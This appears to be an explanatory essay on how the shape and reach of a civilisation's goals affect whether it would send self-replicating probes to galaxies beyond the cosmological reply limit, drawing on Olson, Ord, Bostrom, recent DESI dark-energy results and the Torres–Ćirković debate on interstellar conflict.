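# How the shape and reach of an agent's goals change the case for settling distant space

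## What does it mean for a goal to be aggregative, satisfied by a threshold, or confined to one place?

A civilisation with fast, self-replicating spacecraft could, in principle, settle other galaxies. The accelerating expansion of the universe limits how far it could settle, and limits two-way contact to a much shorter distance. By the time a spacecraft leaving today reached some galaxies, they would be too far away for any signal to get back. Settlers there could build and multiply for as long as their stars burn, but nobody at home would ever learn that they had arrived. In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, the physicist Olson (2022) compares settling such a galaxy to settling the interior of a black hole, and asks why anyone would begin.

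Two civilisations with the same physics, the same single probe to spare and one such galaxy in view can reasonably disagree about whether to launch, because goals differ in reach and in shape. A goal's reach is where outcomes count, which may be everywhere or only in some region. Its shape is how amounts count. More may always be better, or more may add nothing beyond some point.

### Scores, ends and means

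A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. For a commuter who cares only about travel time, that number is minus the length of the journey in minutes. When the agent does not know which outcome will follow an action, it multiplies each possible outcome's number by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the standard rule is to pick the action with the highest expected utility. Say the bus always takes 40 minutes, while the train takes 25 minutes on four days out of five and 80 on the fifth. The train averages 36 minutes, so the commuter takes it.

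Something has final value for an agent if the agent wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value if the agent wants it because it helps to get something else. In Olson's example, parents may want children partly for support in old age, which is an instrumental reason. But people also care about the world their great-great-grandchildren will live in, and since those descendants will support nobody who is alive today, that concern must be for something of final value. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) applies the same distinction to artificial agents. An AI whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi would still have an instrumental reason to gather matter and energy, since computers need both. A distant galaxy could have final value for an agent because of what happens there, or instrumental value because it is useful for something elsewhere.

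Giving a whole civilisation one utility function is a simplification. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) make it openly in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a paper on why nobody has observed alien civilisations. They treat each civilisation as a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a world with a highest level of agency that can solve its internal coordination problems. Olson points out that expansion would also continue without that much unity if each newly settled galaxy found its own reason to settle the next one, even as values drifted. The decision about the first launch still belongs to whoever launches, so theirs is the goal to describe.

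### Reach and shape

A compact way to write a goal is

U = f(V(D)).

An agent's score is U = f(V(D)), where D is the region that counts, V(D) is the total value across all places in that region, and f turns that total into the score. The goal's reach is the choice of D, and its shape is the choice of f.

An agent has a global goal if D is everywhere, and a local goal if D is some stated home region, such as one planet or one galaxy. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom 2014), a paper on simple goals that programmers might give to a superintelligent AI, proposes an intermediate case in which nothing outside a limited "catchment area" counts towards one part of the AI's goal. Bostrom would rather define this area as the AI's nearest counterparts, however far away they are, than as a fixed volume of space. Most of the argument, though, depends on the two extremes,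 "everywhere" and "home".

A goal confined to one place can refer to a fixed place or to one that depends on who holds the goal. Bostrom's 2012 paper mentions an AI whose sole goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Any agent with that goal, wherever it lives, is concerned with the same island. "Let my own planet thrive", however, refers to a different planet when an agent from another planet adopts it. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, calls such goals "indexical". Two AIs that each want high reward for themselves can state their goals in the same words and may have no interest in each other's success. A civilisation that tells its settlers to "protect home" should therefore specify whose home it means.

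For the shape of a goal, three forms of f cover most of what follows.

- The total itself, f(V) = V. Twice as much value gives twice the score. A goal of this form is aggregative.
- A cap, f(V) = min(V, T). Value counts one for one until it reaches the threshold T, and nothing beyond T adds to the score. Thirst is roughly like this: each glass of water helps until one has had enough.
- An all-or-nothing step, f(V) = 1 if V is at least T, and 0 otherwise. A bus fare works this way, since nine-tenths of the fare buys no ride.

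Hedonistic utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total happiness, is the usual example of an aggregative view. Bostrom notes that on this view, one more happy mind adds the same amount whether ten already exist or ten billion. Goals with a cap and goals with a step are both threshold goals. A goal's shape can change a decision even when the facts stay the same. If the commuter cared only about arriving within 45 minutes, she would take the bus, because it would succeed every day and the train only four days out of five.

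Bostrom suggests that human values are "quite resource-satiable", on the ground that people would much prefer the certain use of one galaxy to a 1% chance of using a hundred. An agent that values the total number of galaxies in use is indifferent between the two, because 1% of 100 is 1. An agent whose score is capped at one galaxy prefers the certain option, which scores 1, to the gamble, which has an expected score of 0.01. An agent that scores nothing until it reaches fifty galaxies prefers the gamble, because a 1% chance of success is better than none. Predicting what an agent with a threshold will choose therefore requires knowing where the threshold lies and whether partial progress towards it counts.

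Bostrom offers his comparison as an intuition, not a survey result, and it does not establish that human values have a threshold. A score that rises with the square root of V would produce the same preference, 1 against 0.1, yet it never stops rising, so diminishing returns do not imply a point of "enough". A bounded utility function, one whose score can never exceed some ceiling, does not need a threshold either, since the score may keep approaching the ceiling without ever reaching it.

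Crossing the three shapes with the two extremes of reach gives six cases, each with a sample goal.

| Shape | Everywhere counts | Only home counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | As many happy lives as possible, wherever people live them | As many happy lives as possible in the home galaxy |
| Cap at T | Happy lives anywhere, each one counting until there are a trillion trillion | A good house for each of the home planet's ten billion inhabitants, each house counting |
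| Step at T | At least one civilisation, somewhere, that lasts until the stars burn out | At least 32 paperclips on the home planet |

The paperclip example is adapted from Bostrom's 2012 paper, where the goal is "to make 32 paperclips", with no mention of where. Adding "on the home planet" changes D but not f, which shows that a goal's reach and shape are independent. An agent can also be insatiable about a single galaxy, or easily satisfied about the whole universe. High intelligence doesn't rule out any of the six cases. Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, so it gives no reason to think the six cases are equally likely.

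Discussions of distant settlement sometimes use "satisficing" for a threshold, a small home region, or both. But the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word in the 1950s for a rule of choice, which is to look through the options until one is good enough and then take it. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible is satisficing if it accepts the first plan that yields a million, even though its goal is aggregative. Another agent may want only 32, which is a threshold goal, and still maximise by searching for the plan most likely to produce them. Whether either agent would stop expanding is a separate dispute. Sandberg and colleagues also conflate a goal's shape with its reach in a footnote, where they suggest that "stay at home" civilisations might be common because local resources could eventually satisfy their bounded utility functions. A bound on utility does not by itself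 determine where the value has to be. Their explanation holds if the goal has a threshold low enough for local resources to meet.

Some goals are harder to classify because they have a threshold at each place but add up across places. In a 2014 paper, Bostrom imagines an AI that wants at least one "cookie", a small object such as a particular data file, in every Hubble volume, a region billions of light years across. The AI scores how many regions have one. Bostrom describes such goals as resource-satiable because satisfying each region takes so few resources. In the notation here, the step is in the value at each place, and the total is still a plain sum of those values. Such a goal is therefore global and aggregative, even though a second cookie in the same region adds no value.

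Goals whose value depends on contact are harder to classify. Sandberg and colleagues contrast two possibilities. If true value lies in knowledge shared by a whole civilisation, a settlement out of contact adds little or nothing to it, whereas contact is irrelevant if value lies in the happiness or beauty of what exists at each place. Only value of the second kind is a sum over separate places. The simplest way to treat the shared-knowledge goal is to let D be whatever region stays in contact with home, which makes it a local goal with an unusually large home region.

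### Three ways of being out of contact

"Causally disconnected" can describe places in very different situations. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) maps the relevant boundaries, which can be summarized for the launch decision as follows.

Some places are so far away that nothing we send now, not even light, will ever reach them, because the space in between is expanding too fast. Ord calls the region we can still reach the affectable universe; we will call it the reachable region. We can still see galaxies outside it through telescopes, because the light now arriving from them left long ago.

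A craft can reach some places only after the expansion of the universe has made it impossible to return or send a signal home. Ord puts the turning point for travel at the speed of light at half the radius of the reachable region, and notes that explorers who go past it would be isolated from Earth forever. Slower craft arrive later, so they lose contact at a shorter distance. The reply limit, R1, is the greatest distance from which a new settlement could still get one signal home. In the part of the reachable region beyond it, called the no-reply region, people at home can affect what happens without being affected by it. They would go on receiving old light from a galaxy there, ever dimmer and redder, but would never see the settlers arrive.

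Other places are in contact now but will lose it later. Gravity holds our small group of galaxies together but does not bind it to neighbouring groups, and Ord calculates that in roughly 150 billion years no signal will be able to cross between them. Until then, a settlement in a neighbouring group could exchange messages with home. Unlike a settlement in the no-reply region, it could send back discoveries, warnings or even materials while the route was open.

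A launch cannot change anything in an unreachable place, so the decision concerns only reachable galaxies, from which signals can either never return or return only for a limited time. Unreachable places may still matter to an agent with a global goal, because what exists there counts toward the total it evaluates. Their contribution is part of the background value, which is the value that exists whatever the agent does.

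### The launch test

An agent that maximises expected utility should launch if the expected gain in U exceeds what the launch costs in U. To write this out, let W be the value in D if there is no launch, including any background value there. Let c be the value in D that the agent gives up by spending resources on the probe, and let g be the value in D that a successful settlement would add. If the mission succeeds with probability p, and a failure adds nothing, the agent should launch when

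p × [f(W − c + g) − f(W − c)] > f(W) − f(W − c).

The left side is the expected gain in score and the right side is the cost. If W is uncertain, the agent averages each side over W's possible values. The goal's reach affects g, which includes only effects inside D. For an agent with a local goal, a thriving world in a distant galaxy adds to g only so far as it changes something at home. The goal's shape is represented by f, which determines how much a given g or c changes the score. Costs must also be measured in score rather than tonnes of metal, because giving up the same tonne may matter a good deal to an agent still short of its threshold and not at all to one far above it.

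Time complicates the comparison, because an agent must use resources now for a benefit that may be billions of years away. If it discounts the future by even one part in a million per year, a benefit ten billion years away shrinks by a factor of more than 10^4,000, and almost no intergalactic project would seem worthwhile. Sandberg and colleagues give reasons to expect more patience from an advanced civilisation: it has probably reduced the risks that make waiting dangerous, and it may be able to pause its own minds until the benefit arrives. They also think that impatient civilisations would rarely undertake projects on this scale. These are reasons to expect low discount rates among civilisations that launch, but they do not show that impatience is a mistake. For comparing goals, it is simplest to assume that V counts a good life equally whenever it occurs.

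Settling distant space may well take few resources. Bostrom argues that once self-copying probes exist, a civilisation could gradually settle a large part of the observable universe, if it is uninhabited, by building and launching a single successful probe. But if the expected gain in the agent's score is exactly zero, any loss in score from using those resources, however small, is a reason to stay at home. If there is no loss either, the agent is indifferent and the test favours neither choice.

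## How much of the universe could be settled but never heard from again?

If a civilisation could travel at close to the speed of light, about seven-eighths of the galaxies it could settle, or more than 17 billion, would be too far away for settlers' messages ever to reach home. At a tenth of the speed of light, the share falls to a quarter and the number to about 5 million. Both estimates are based on how far light leaving us today can ever travel, and on simple calculations of how long journeys and messages would take. They also assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, which astronomers have had some reason to question since 2024.

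### Why light can only get so far

Cosmologists describe the expansion with a scale factor, a(t), which is the distance between two widely separated galaxies at time t divided by the distance between them today. It equals 1 now and will equal 2 when such distances have doubled. Comoving distance is the distance at time t divided by a(t), which removes the effect of expansion, so a galaxy 5 billion light years away today will still be at a comoving distance of about 5 billion light years in the far future.

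Light passes through one light year of space every year. Once the gaps have doubled, though, a light year of space makes up only half as much of the comoving grid as it does now, so light gets past galaxies at half the present rate. To find how far a signal sent today can ever get, add up 1/a over all future time:

Rmax = c ∫ dt / a(t), from today onwards without end.

This sum is finite only if a grows fast enough. In ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology, an unexplained "dark energy" fills space at a constant density and makes the expansion accelerate. Ord calculates that distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. At that rate, light covers about 8.7 billion comoving light years in the first 12 billion years, and in each later period of 12 billion years it covers half as much as in the one before. The total approaches 17.3 billion light years but never exceeds it. If distances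 grew only in proportion to time, light would cover as much comoving distance between year 20 billion and year 40 billion as between year 10 billion and year 20 billion, and as much again by year 80 billion, so it would eventually reach any galaxy.

The limit for a signal leaving today is a little under 17.3 billion light years, because space is currently expanding faster than its long-run rate. Ord puts it at 16.5 billion, and Olson, using slightly different measurements, at 16.6 billion. Ord estimates that the sphere within this limit contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those we can observe. It includes some galaxies that are already receding faster than light, and Ord notes that even astrophysicists get this wrong. Light sent after such a galaxy can sometimes catch up because the expansion carries the light along too.

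The radius of the reachable region is shrinking by about one light year per year, which puts roughly three more galaxies out of reach each year. This is very slow relative to the whole region. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. Ord concludes that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion.

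### Olson's travel budget

Olson treats Rmax as a budget, and anything that takes time uses up the distance light could have covered in that time. Suppose a craft travels at half the speed of light to a galaxy 5 billion light years away. Light could have gone 10 billion light years during the trip, so 6.6 billion of the original 16.6 billion are left. The settlers' first message home uses another 5 billion, which leaves 1.6 billion. A reply would need 5 billion, so it would never reach the settlers.

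In general, a trip to distance R at speed v (as a fraction of the speed of light) uses R/v, and each one-way message afterwards uses R. If Rn is the distance at which exactly n messages fit, with nothing left over, then

Rn/v + n·Rn = Rmax, and so Rn = v·Rmax / (1 + vn).

With n = 0 this gives v·Rmax, the farthest distance at which anyone could settle. With n = 1 it gives the reply limit, R1 = v·Rmax / (1 + v). Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of the settled volume that lies within Rn is

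1 / (1 + vn)³.

The share beyond the reply limit is therefore 1 − 1/(1 + v)³. The table gives this share for several speeds, with distances in billions of comoving light years. The galaxy counts assume that Ord's 20 billion galaxies are spread evenly.

| Speed | Farthest settlement | Reply limit | Share beyond reply limit | Galaxies beyond it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1c | 1.7 | 1.5 | 25% | 5 million |
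| 0.26c | 4.3 | 3.4 | 50% | 180 million |
| 0.5c | 8.3 | 5.5 | 70% | 1.8 billion |
| 0.9c | 14.9 | 7.9 | 85% | 12 billion |
| Close to c | 16.6 | 8.3 | 87.5% | 17.5 billion |

Increasing the speed of the craft from 0.5c to nearly c adds about 1.8 billion galaxies from which settlers could send word home and almost 16 billion from which they could not.

Rmax cancels out of the formula for the share of settleable galaxies that could never reply. A civilisation that waits a billion years before launching has fewer galaxies to settle, but the same fraction of them will be beyond its reply limit. During the wait, some galaxies that could have replied to an earlier launch will have crossed that limit.

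R1 is also a generous limit, because it sets no deadline for the message to arrive. If a craft travelling at nearly the speed of light founds a settlement only 3 million light years inside the limit, about 6 million light years of the budget remain when the settlement's first message gets home. On Ord's figures, the budget falls to that level when the universe is about 150 billion years old (it is 13.8 billion now). By then expansion will have stretched the message's waves more than a thousandfold, and picking it up would take an enormous receiver. The settlers must also spend time building a transmitter, which uses more of the budget. The distance from which a readable message could be expected is therefore somewhat less than R1, and the no-reply region is in practice somewhat larger than the table suggests.

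Settlements in the no-reply region are cut off from home but can still signal other settlements. A craft that travels 12 billion light years at close to the speed of light has 4.6 billion light years of its budget left on arrival, so its signals can get back to within 7.4 billion light years of home. Settlers 8 billion light years out would eventually hear from it, but they couldn't pass the news on to home, because a relayed signal can't arrive sooner than a direct one.

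Most of these settlers would arrive while stars were still burning. Ord calculates that craft moving at a constant speed would get to half of their reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and to 99% of them within 100 billion, whereas the smallest stars burn for trillions of years.

### What the calculation assumes

Olson assumes that signals travel at the speed of light, that spacecraft are slower, and that ΛCDM stays roughly true for as long as life is active. The result depends more on two other assumptions.

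One assumption is that settlement spreads at a constant speed relative to the comoving grid. A single coasting craft would slow down, because expansion reduces the momentum of anything moving through space. If it leaves at 0.9c, it will be down to about 0.72c by the time the gaps between galaxies have doubled. Ord says that coasting can reduce the distance a craft reaches by as much as half. Olson instead models a chain of shorter hops, in which each newly settled galaxy launches fresh craft at full speed towards every galaxy within some range. Averaged over many hops, the frontier advances at a nearly constant speed, v. This average includes any time spent on stops, so it will be lower than the top speed of the craft.

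The other assumption is that no rival civilisation blocks the expansion. Olson makes it to get a simple limiting case, and says that collisions with other expanding civilisations are possible and perhaps quite likely. Rivals would affect the no-reply region most, because it is the outermost part of the territory and settlers from home would reach it last. If another civilisation already held everything more than 8 billion light years away, even settlers travelling at nearly the speed of light would have almost nothing left to settle beyond their reply limit.

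The formula also treats matter as evenly spread, which is reasonable over distances of 300 million light years or more. Ord calculates that a civilisation needs an average speed of about 2% of the speed of light to get that far. At lower speeds, the result depends on which galaxies are nearby, and below about 0.2% a craft launched from Earth would not escape the Milky Way.

### Why our own group stays in touch

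None of this applies within the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies, because gravity keeps them from drifting apart. A message between any two of them takes at most a few million years, and that would still be true in a trillion years.

The same conclusion follows from the budget. Two galaxies that stay a fixed number of ordinary light years apart get closer together on the comoving grid as it stretches. Each message therefore uses less of the budget than the one before, so a finite budget can cover an unlimited number of messages.

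Just outside the Local Group, the number of messages that a settlement and home could exchange is finite but large. Olson takes NGC 300, about 6 million light years away, as the nearest large galaxy not bound to ours, and calculates that about 2,770 one-way messages could pass between a settlement there and home. The figure is about 1,510 for the IC 342 group, at 11 million light years, and around 70 for the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, at 230 million light years. The number falls gradually with distance, reaching zero billions of light years away at the edge of the no-reply region.

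### What a launch costs

The energy needed to accelerate a craft of mass m to speed v is (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), with v here in ordinary units. For a one-tonne craft at 0.9c, this is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules. Ord estimates that humanity uses about 12 trillion watts, and at that rate it would take nearly four months to generate this much energy. The Sun emits the same amount in less than a millionth of a second.

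A civilisation that had built collectors around its star could send a hundred such craft to each of the roughly 15 billion galaxies within range at 0.9c using about five days of the star's output. If the launchers wasted 99% of the energy, it would need about a year and a half of output. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg reached a still lower figure in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), where the six hours are how long the Sun would have to power the launches.

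All such estimates depend on self-replicating probes. Each probe has to carry a small factory that can use local rock and starlight to build a larger one, and then build more probes. Olson argues that this requires no speculative physics, because living things already copy themselves. The probes also would not have to carry human bodies. Common estimates put the information in a human brain at hundreds of terabytes, and DNA storage already holds hundreds of petabytes per gram. On those figures, one gram could hold the information in roughly a thousand brains.

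If settlement proceeds by hops, home may need to supply energy for only a handful of craft, and later settlers supply it for every launch across the reply limit. Sending craft directly leaves more of the choice with home, but home must then supply much more energy to reach higher speeds. Going from 0.5c to 0.9c takes about eight times as much energy per craft and puts nearly six times as many galaxies within range. Going from 0.9c to 0.99c multiplies the energy by almost five again but adds only a third more galaxies.

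Supplying the energy is probably easier than building a craft that can work after millions of years in the dark, survive collisions with dust at enormous speed, and then stop. Ord points out that carrying fuel for braking greatly increases the launch mass, although the craft's gradual loss of speed in flight would help. In the launch test, these problems lower p, the probability of success, far more than they raise c, the value given up at home. For a civilisation that already has the collectors, c is only slightly above zero.

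### If dark energy is weakening

Everything so far relies on dark energy keeping a constant density. The strongest evidence against that comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey that uses a telescope in Arizona to map galaxies in three dimensions. Sound waves in the early universe made one particular spacing between galaxies slightly more likely. Astronomers can work out how fast space was expanding at different times by measuring how large that spacing looks at different distances from Earth.

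In 2024, the DESI collaboration saw the first hints that dark energy changes over time. In March 2025, it published results from its first three years of data, which on their own fit a constant dark energy well. But *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) found that, if dark energy is constant, these results are somewhat inconsistent with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. A changing dark energy fits the two sets of data together better, at a significance of 3.1σ. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a mismatch that large about once in 500 tries. Physicists usually want 5σ, or less than one in a million, before they claim a discovery.

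Exploding stars called type Ia supernovae provide another measure of distance. In 2025, the strength of the evidence that dark energy changes over time depended heavily on which supernova sample was used. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) gives the DESI analysis's figures as 2.8σ with the Pantheon+ sample, 3.8σ with Union3 and 4.2σ with the sample from the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project in Chile. That spread suggested a problem with at least one sample. The Dark Energy Survey's supernovae have since been recalibrated, which weakened the evidence for change, according to *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances* (2026).

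The 2026 results agree with each other much better, at around 3σ. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), which adds information from hydrogen gas in front of distant quasars, gives 2.7σ with the microwave background and 3.2σ when supernovae are added. Grouping the galaxies differently barely changes the result, since *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2026) got 3.2σ to 3.4σ from three versions of the analysis. *Supernovae Unite* (2026) merged Pantheon+ with the recalibrated sample into a set of 2,884 supernovae and found 3.3σ. A companion paper on the supernovae's host galaxies, also called *Supernovae Unite* (2026), reports that all three samples now give about 3σ when combined with the other data.

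These results all rely on the same DESI map and the same microwave background, so they don't independently confirm each other. *Supernovae Unite* also reports that a Bayesian comparison, which penalises a theory for having extra adjustable numbers, only weakly favours changing dark energy. The Dark Energy Survey's final results, which draw on four techniques, support constant dark energy, according to STFC's *Scientists release most detailed analysis on expanding Universe*.

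Cosmologists disagree about how to interpret the DESI result. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" by it. George Efstathiou of Cambridge told Schilling that the team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, and that he is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong. That chance corresponds to slightly more than 4σ, close to the highest of the 2025 figures. At the 3.2σ that the collaboration reported in July 2026, it would be nearer 1 in 700. Innovate UK's *DESI completes 3D map of the Universe and continues exploring* reports that by April 2026 DESI had finished its planned five-year map, with 47 million galaxies and quasars. The Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Κοσμική ανατροπή* (2026) says the first papers from the full data should appear by 2027.

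The reply limit depends on w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. If that density is constant, w = −1. If w stays fixed at a value above −1, a eventually grows in proportion to t^(2/(3(1 + w))). The sum that defines Rmax is finite only if that exponent is greater than 1, which requires w to be below −1/3.

Slowly weakening dark energy would therefore move the reply limit outwards without removing it. With w fixed at −0.9 and Ord's other values unchanged, the travel budget rises from 16.5 to about 19 billion light years. At −0.7 it is about 30 billion. The reply limit and the farthest settlement both move out in proportion, so the shares in the table stay the same. A civilisation expanding at close to the speed of light would have more settlements but would still never hear from seven-eighths of them.

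If w rises above −1/3 and stays there, expansion stops accelerating and the reply limit disappears, so any settlement could eventually get a message home. Ord adds that the gain in usable territory might be smaller than it sounds, since most matter may have decayed before anyone reached the farthest galaxies, and other civilisations would probably have claimed much of the rest.

The DESI analyses describe a changing w with the formula w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a). *Supernovae Unite* finds w₀ = −0.86 and wₐ = −0.60, so w was about −1.16 when the universe was half its present size and is −0.86 now. If the formula continues to hold, w will rise past −1/3 in a little over ten billion years, when the gaps between galaxies are about 1.9 times their present size. Taken literally, the best fit to the current data therefore implies no reply limit. But astronomers chose this straight-line formula to summarise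 the past, and no theory behind it implies that the line continues. The value of w could just as well level off at −0.8, and no observation made today can rule that out. It seems reasonable to keep the finite limit as the working assumption, while allowing some probability that signals from the "no-reply" region would reach home after all.

Schilling also describes a more remote possibility, in which dark energy fades so far that gravity takes over and the universe collapses. Galaxies would then draw together, and messages between them would have less distance to cross. But light can cover only a finite comoving distance before the collapse is complete, so some settlements could still be too far away for a message to get home in time.

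## Would an agent that adds up value everywhere settle galaxies it will never hear from?

Yes, as long as it expects the settlement to do more good than harm. When an agent's score is simply the total value everywhere, the background value W cancels out of the launch test, which leaves

p × g > c.

Here p is the chance of a successful settlement, g is the value it would add and c is the value the agent gives up to launch. Contact can affect these numbers indirectly, because settlers who can ask for advice may be more likely to succeed and can send discoveries home. But contact is not itself a term in the rule. A happy life 12 billion light years away adds as much to the total as one nearby, whether or not anyone at home hears of it.

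### Ten trillion lives a second

The best-known version of this case is Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates how many people could have lived on the starlight that now goes to waste. It assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes our own, has 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling the supercluster. If the settlers were minds running on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

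Bostrom argues that someone need not be a utilitarian to see this as an enormous loss. His argument requires a goal that adds up value without discounting the future, though he loosens both conditions. Someone who also values diversity, which may grow more slowly as the population rises, would reach a similar conclusion if a significant part of what they value still adds up. Bostrom sets aside the possibility of infinitely many people, which would make the totals hard to compare.

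The Virgo Supercluster is well inside the reply limit. Bostrom chose it because it was big enough to make his point, and because other civilisations are more likely to have claimed parts of a larger region. The second is a good reason to expect less from distant galaxies, but at any distance his method is to count the stars, estimate how many lives each could support, and add up the lives.

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose very little of what extinction would. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's estimate of how fast galaxies become unreachable puts the acceptable delay at about 50 million years. An aggregative agent therefore has almost no reason to hurry, though it has a strong reason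 to launch eventually.

### How small a chance is enough

On the energy figures already given, sending a hundred one-tonne craft to a galaxy at 0.9c would take about three thousandths of a second of the Sun's output, even if the launchers wasted 99% of it. On Bostrom's lower estimate, that output could instead have supported ten billion people for the same length of time, which adds up to about one year of life for one person.

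A galaxy with ten billion stars could support 10²⁰ people at a time. If that population flourished for a billion years, the settlement would be worth 10²⁹ years of life, and the launch would break even with a 1 in 10²⁹ chance of success.

Besides using energy, a launch requires somebody to design the craft and build the collectors. The last column of the table therefore assumes a much larger sacrifice, equal to everything a star could support for a century. Each entry in the last two columns is the lowest chance of success at which a launch would be worthwhile.

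| Successful settlement | Years of life added | Cost: one year of life | Cost: a star's output for a century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One star for a century | 10¹² | 1 in a trillion | Certainty |
| One star for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |
| Ten billion stars for a billion years | 10²⁹ | 1 in 10²⁹ | 1 in 10¹⁷ |

Replacing the people with computer minds would not change the break-even chance, because a star's output would support more minds both at home and in the distant galaxy. The break-even chance depends on how much starlight the project uses compared with how much the settlers would later use.

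Nobody can estimate a probability as small as 1 in 10²⁹, but the case for launching does not depend on such an estimate. If engineers thought a mission had even a 1% chance of creating a good settlement, the resources needed to launch it would be negligible compared with the expected benefit. The decision would then depend on how likely the settlement was to turn out badly.

### Mistakes nobody can report

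A craft bound for the no-reply region can report on its condition until it crosses the reply limit, and settlements closer to home can report how the same design worked for them. But people at home would never find out whether the settlers had arrived, or what they did next.

Home could send new orders to the craft after launch, but only for a time. A message takes as long to travel out as to travel back, so if settlers arrive too late for any message of theirs to reach home, a message that leaves home at that moment can never reach them either. Any order that is to reach such a settlement must therefore leave home before the settlers arrive.

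On Olson's cosmology, a craft that travels 12 billion light years at close to the speed of light takes about 22 billion years to arrive, but only orders sent within about five and a half billion years of launch will ever reach it. Because the expansion of space stretches the gap between the craft and any order that follows it, an order sent a billion years after launch arrives about four billion years after the settlers do.

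An aggregative agent should therefore test its instructions before settling distant galaxies. It could give them to settlers in the Local Group and observe the results for five million years. On Ord's figures, that delay would put only about 0.1% of the reachable galaxies out of range, so the trial would be worthwhile if it improved the expected result by more than that. But it couldn't show how a settlement would behave after a billion years, and a trial that long would put a fifth of the galaxies out of range.

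Even settlers who begin with the right goals may not keep them. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, argues that the risk of values drifting apart grows with the travel time between settlements. He cites an estimate, based on historical empires, that a government can't function if messages take more than about three months each way. By that standard, home could not govern a settlement at even the nearest star, 4.2 light years away. Home would therefore lose control of settlers long before they reached the reply limit, beyond which it would also lose the chance to find out what went wrong.

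Suppose settlement spreads outwards in hops of 100 million light years, and at each hop there is a 1% chance that the settlers permanently abandon the original goal. After 120 hops, or 12 billion light years, about 30% of settlements would still pursue it. With a 0.1% chance per hop, about 89% would. If settlements that abandoned the goal were worth nothing, this drift would reduce the expected value of the outermost settlements by about 70% in the first case and 11% in the second. Neither reduction is nearly large enough to overturn the case for launching.

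But Olson notes that drift may not stop the expansion, so the launching civilisation could start something that keeps growing after its original purpose is lost.

Competition between probes to spread fastest would probably do little to weed out those carrying instructions to create happy lives after arrival, because the instructions would barely slow them. Any self-copying probe needs software, star maps and engineering designs, which could take up exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of storage. The instructions might add one part in a billion to that. Since most of a probe's mass would be fuel, shielding and machinery, they might slow it by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind a rival without them.

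A civilisation that wants happy lives can expand almost as fast as one that wants only territory, because it can put nearly everything into expansion until its probes reach the farthest reachable galaxies, and use the resources for happy lives afterwards. The tiny difference in speed matters little because the reachable region is finite, though it would matter if expansion could go on forever.

Probes can also compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors, which should make accidental changes much rarer than mutations in living things. But error correction doesn't stop intelligent settlers from changing their minds on purpose, and if the original instructions were wrong, the probes would copy the mistake just as accurately.

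### When a settlement could be worse than nothing

So far a failed mission has cost only the resources spent on it. If there is also a chance q of a bad settlement, which would reduce the total by b, the rule becomes

p × g − q × b > c.

Because c is so small, the decision depends almost entirely on whether p × g is larger than q × b. Even a small chance of a flourishing galaxy can then justify a launch, but an equally small chance of a galaxy full of misery would be a serious reason against it.

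In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), the philosopher Torres argues that widespread settlement would probably turn out badly. Settlers on different worlds would evolve and re-engineer themselves into different species, with cultures that could barely understand one another. Each would have reason to fear the others, and would arm itself even if it wanted peace. Torres argues that space is too big for Hobbes's solution to this kind of trap, a state strong enough to keep order, because a government could not respond in time to a conflict it heard about years later. The threat of retaliation would not work well either, because with billions of civilisations, the victim of an attack might not know who was responsible.

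Torres first made the case in the journal *Futures*. The blog post *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) sets out the argument premise by premise and quotes its conclusion that "the longer the delay, the better".

Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, disputes nearly every step of this argument. He argues that aggression is a product of natural selection, so beings that have left biological evolution behind may not share it. He also thinks that defenders would have a huge advantage over attackers who had to cross interstellar space, and that anyone who wanted more resources could go to one of the billions of undefended stars. Torres had raised the possibility of weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take the energy from converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns, and at least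 tens of millions of years.

Ćirković's points about distance and defence seem stronger than his point about human nature. Two civilisations could fear each other without an inherited taste for violence, and he accepts that conflicting goals could still cause disputes. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* objects more simply that settlements have little to fight about if they rarely communicate and don't compete for the same resources.

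Settlements in the no-reply region cannot attack home, because nothing that leaves them can ever reach it. A fleet would never arrive, and neither would a collapse of empty space spreading at the speed of light, which Torres mentions as a speculative possibility that someone could set off. Ćirković says in passing that the loss of contact between distant settlements supports Torres's argument. That loss does make a common government impossible, but it also makes war between those settlements impossible.

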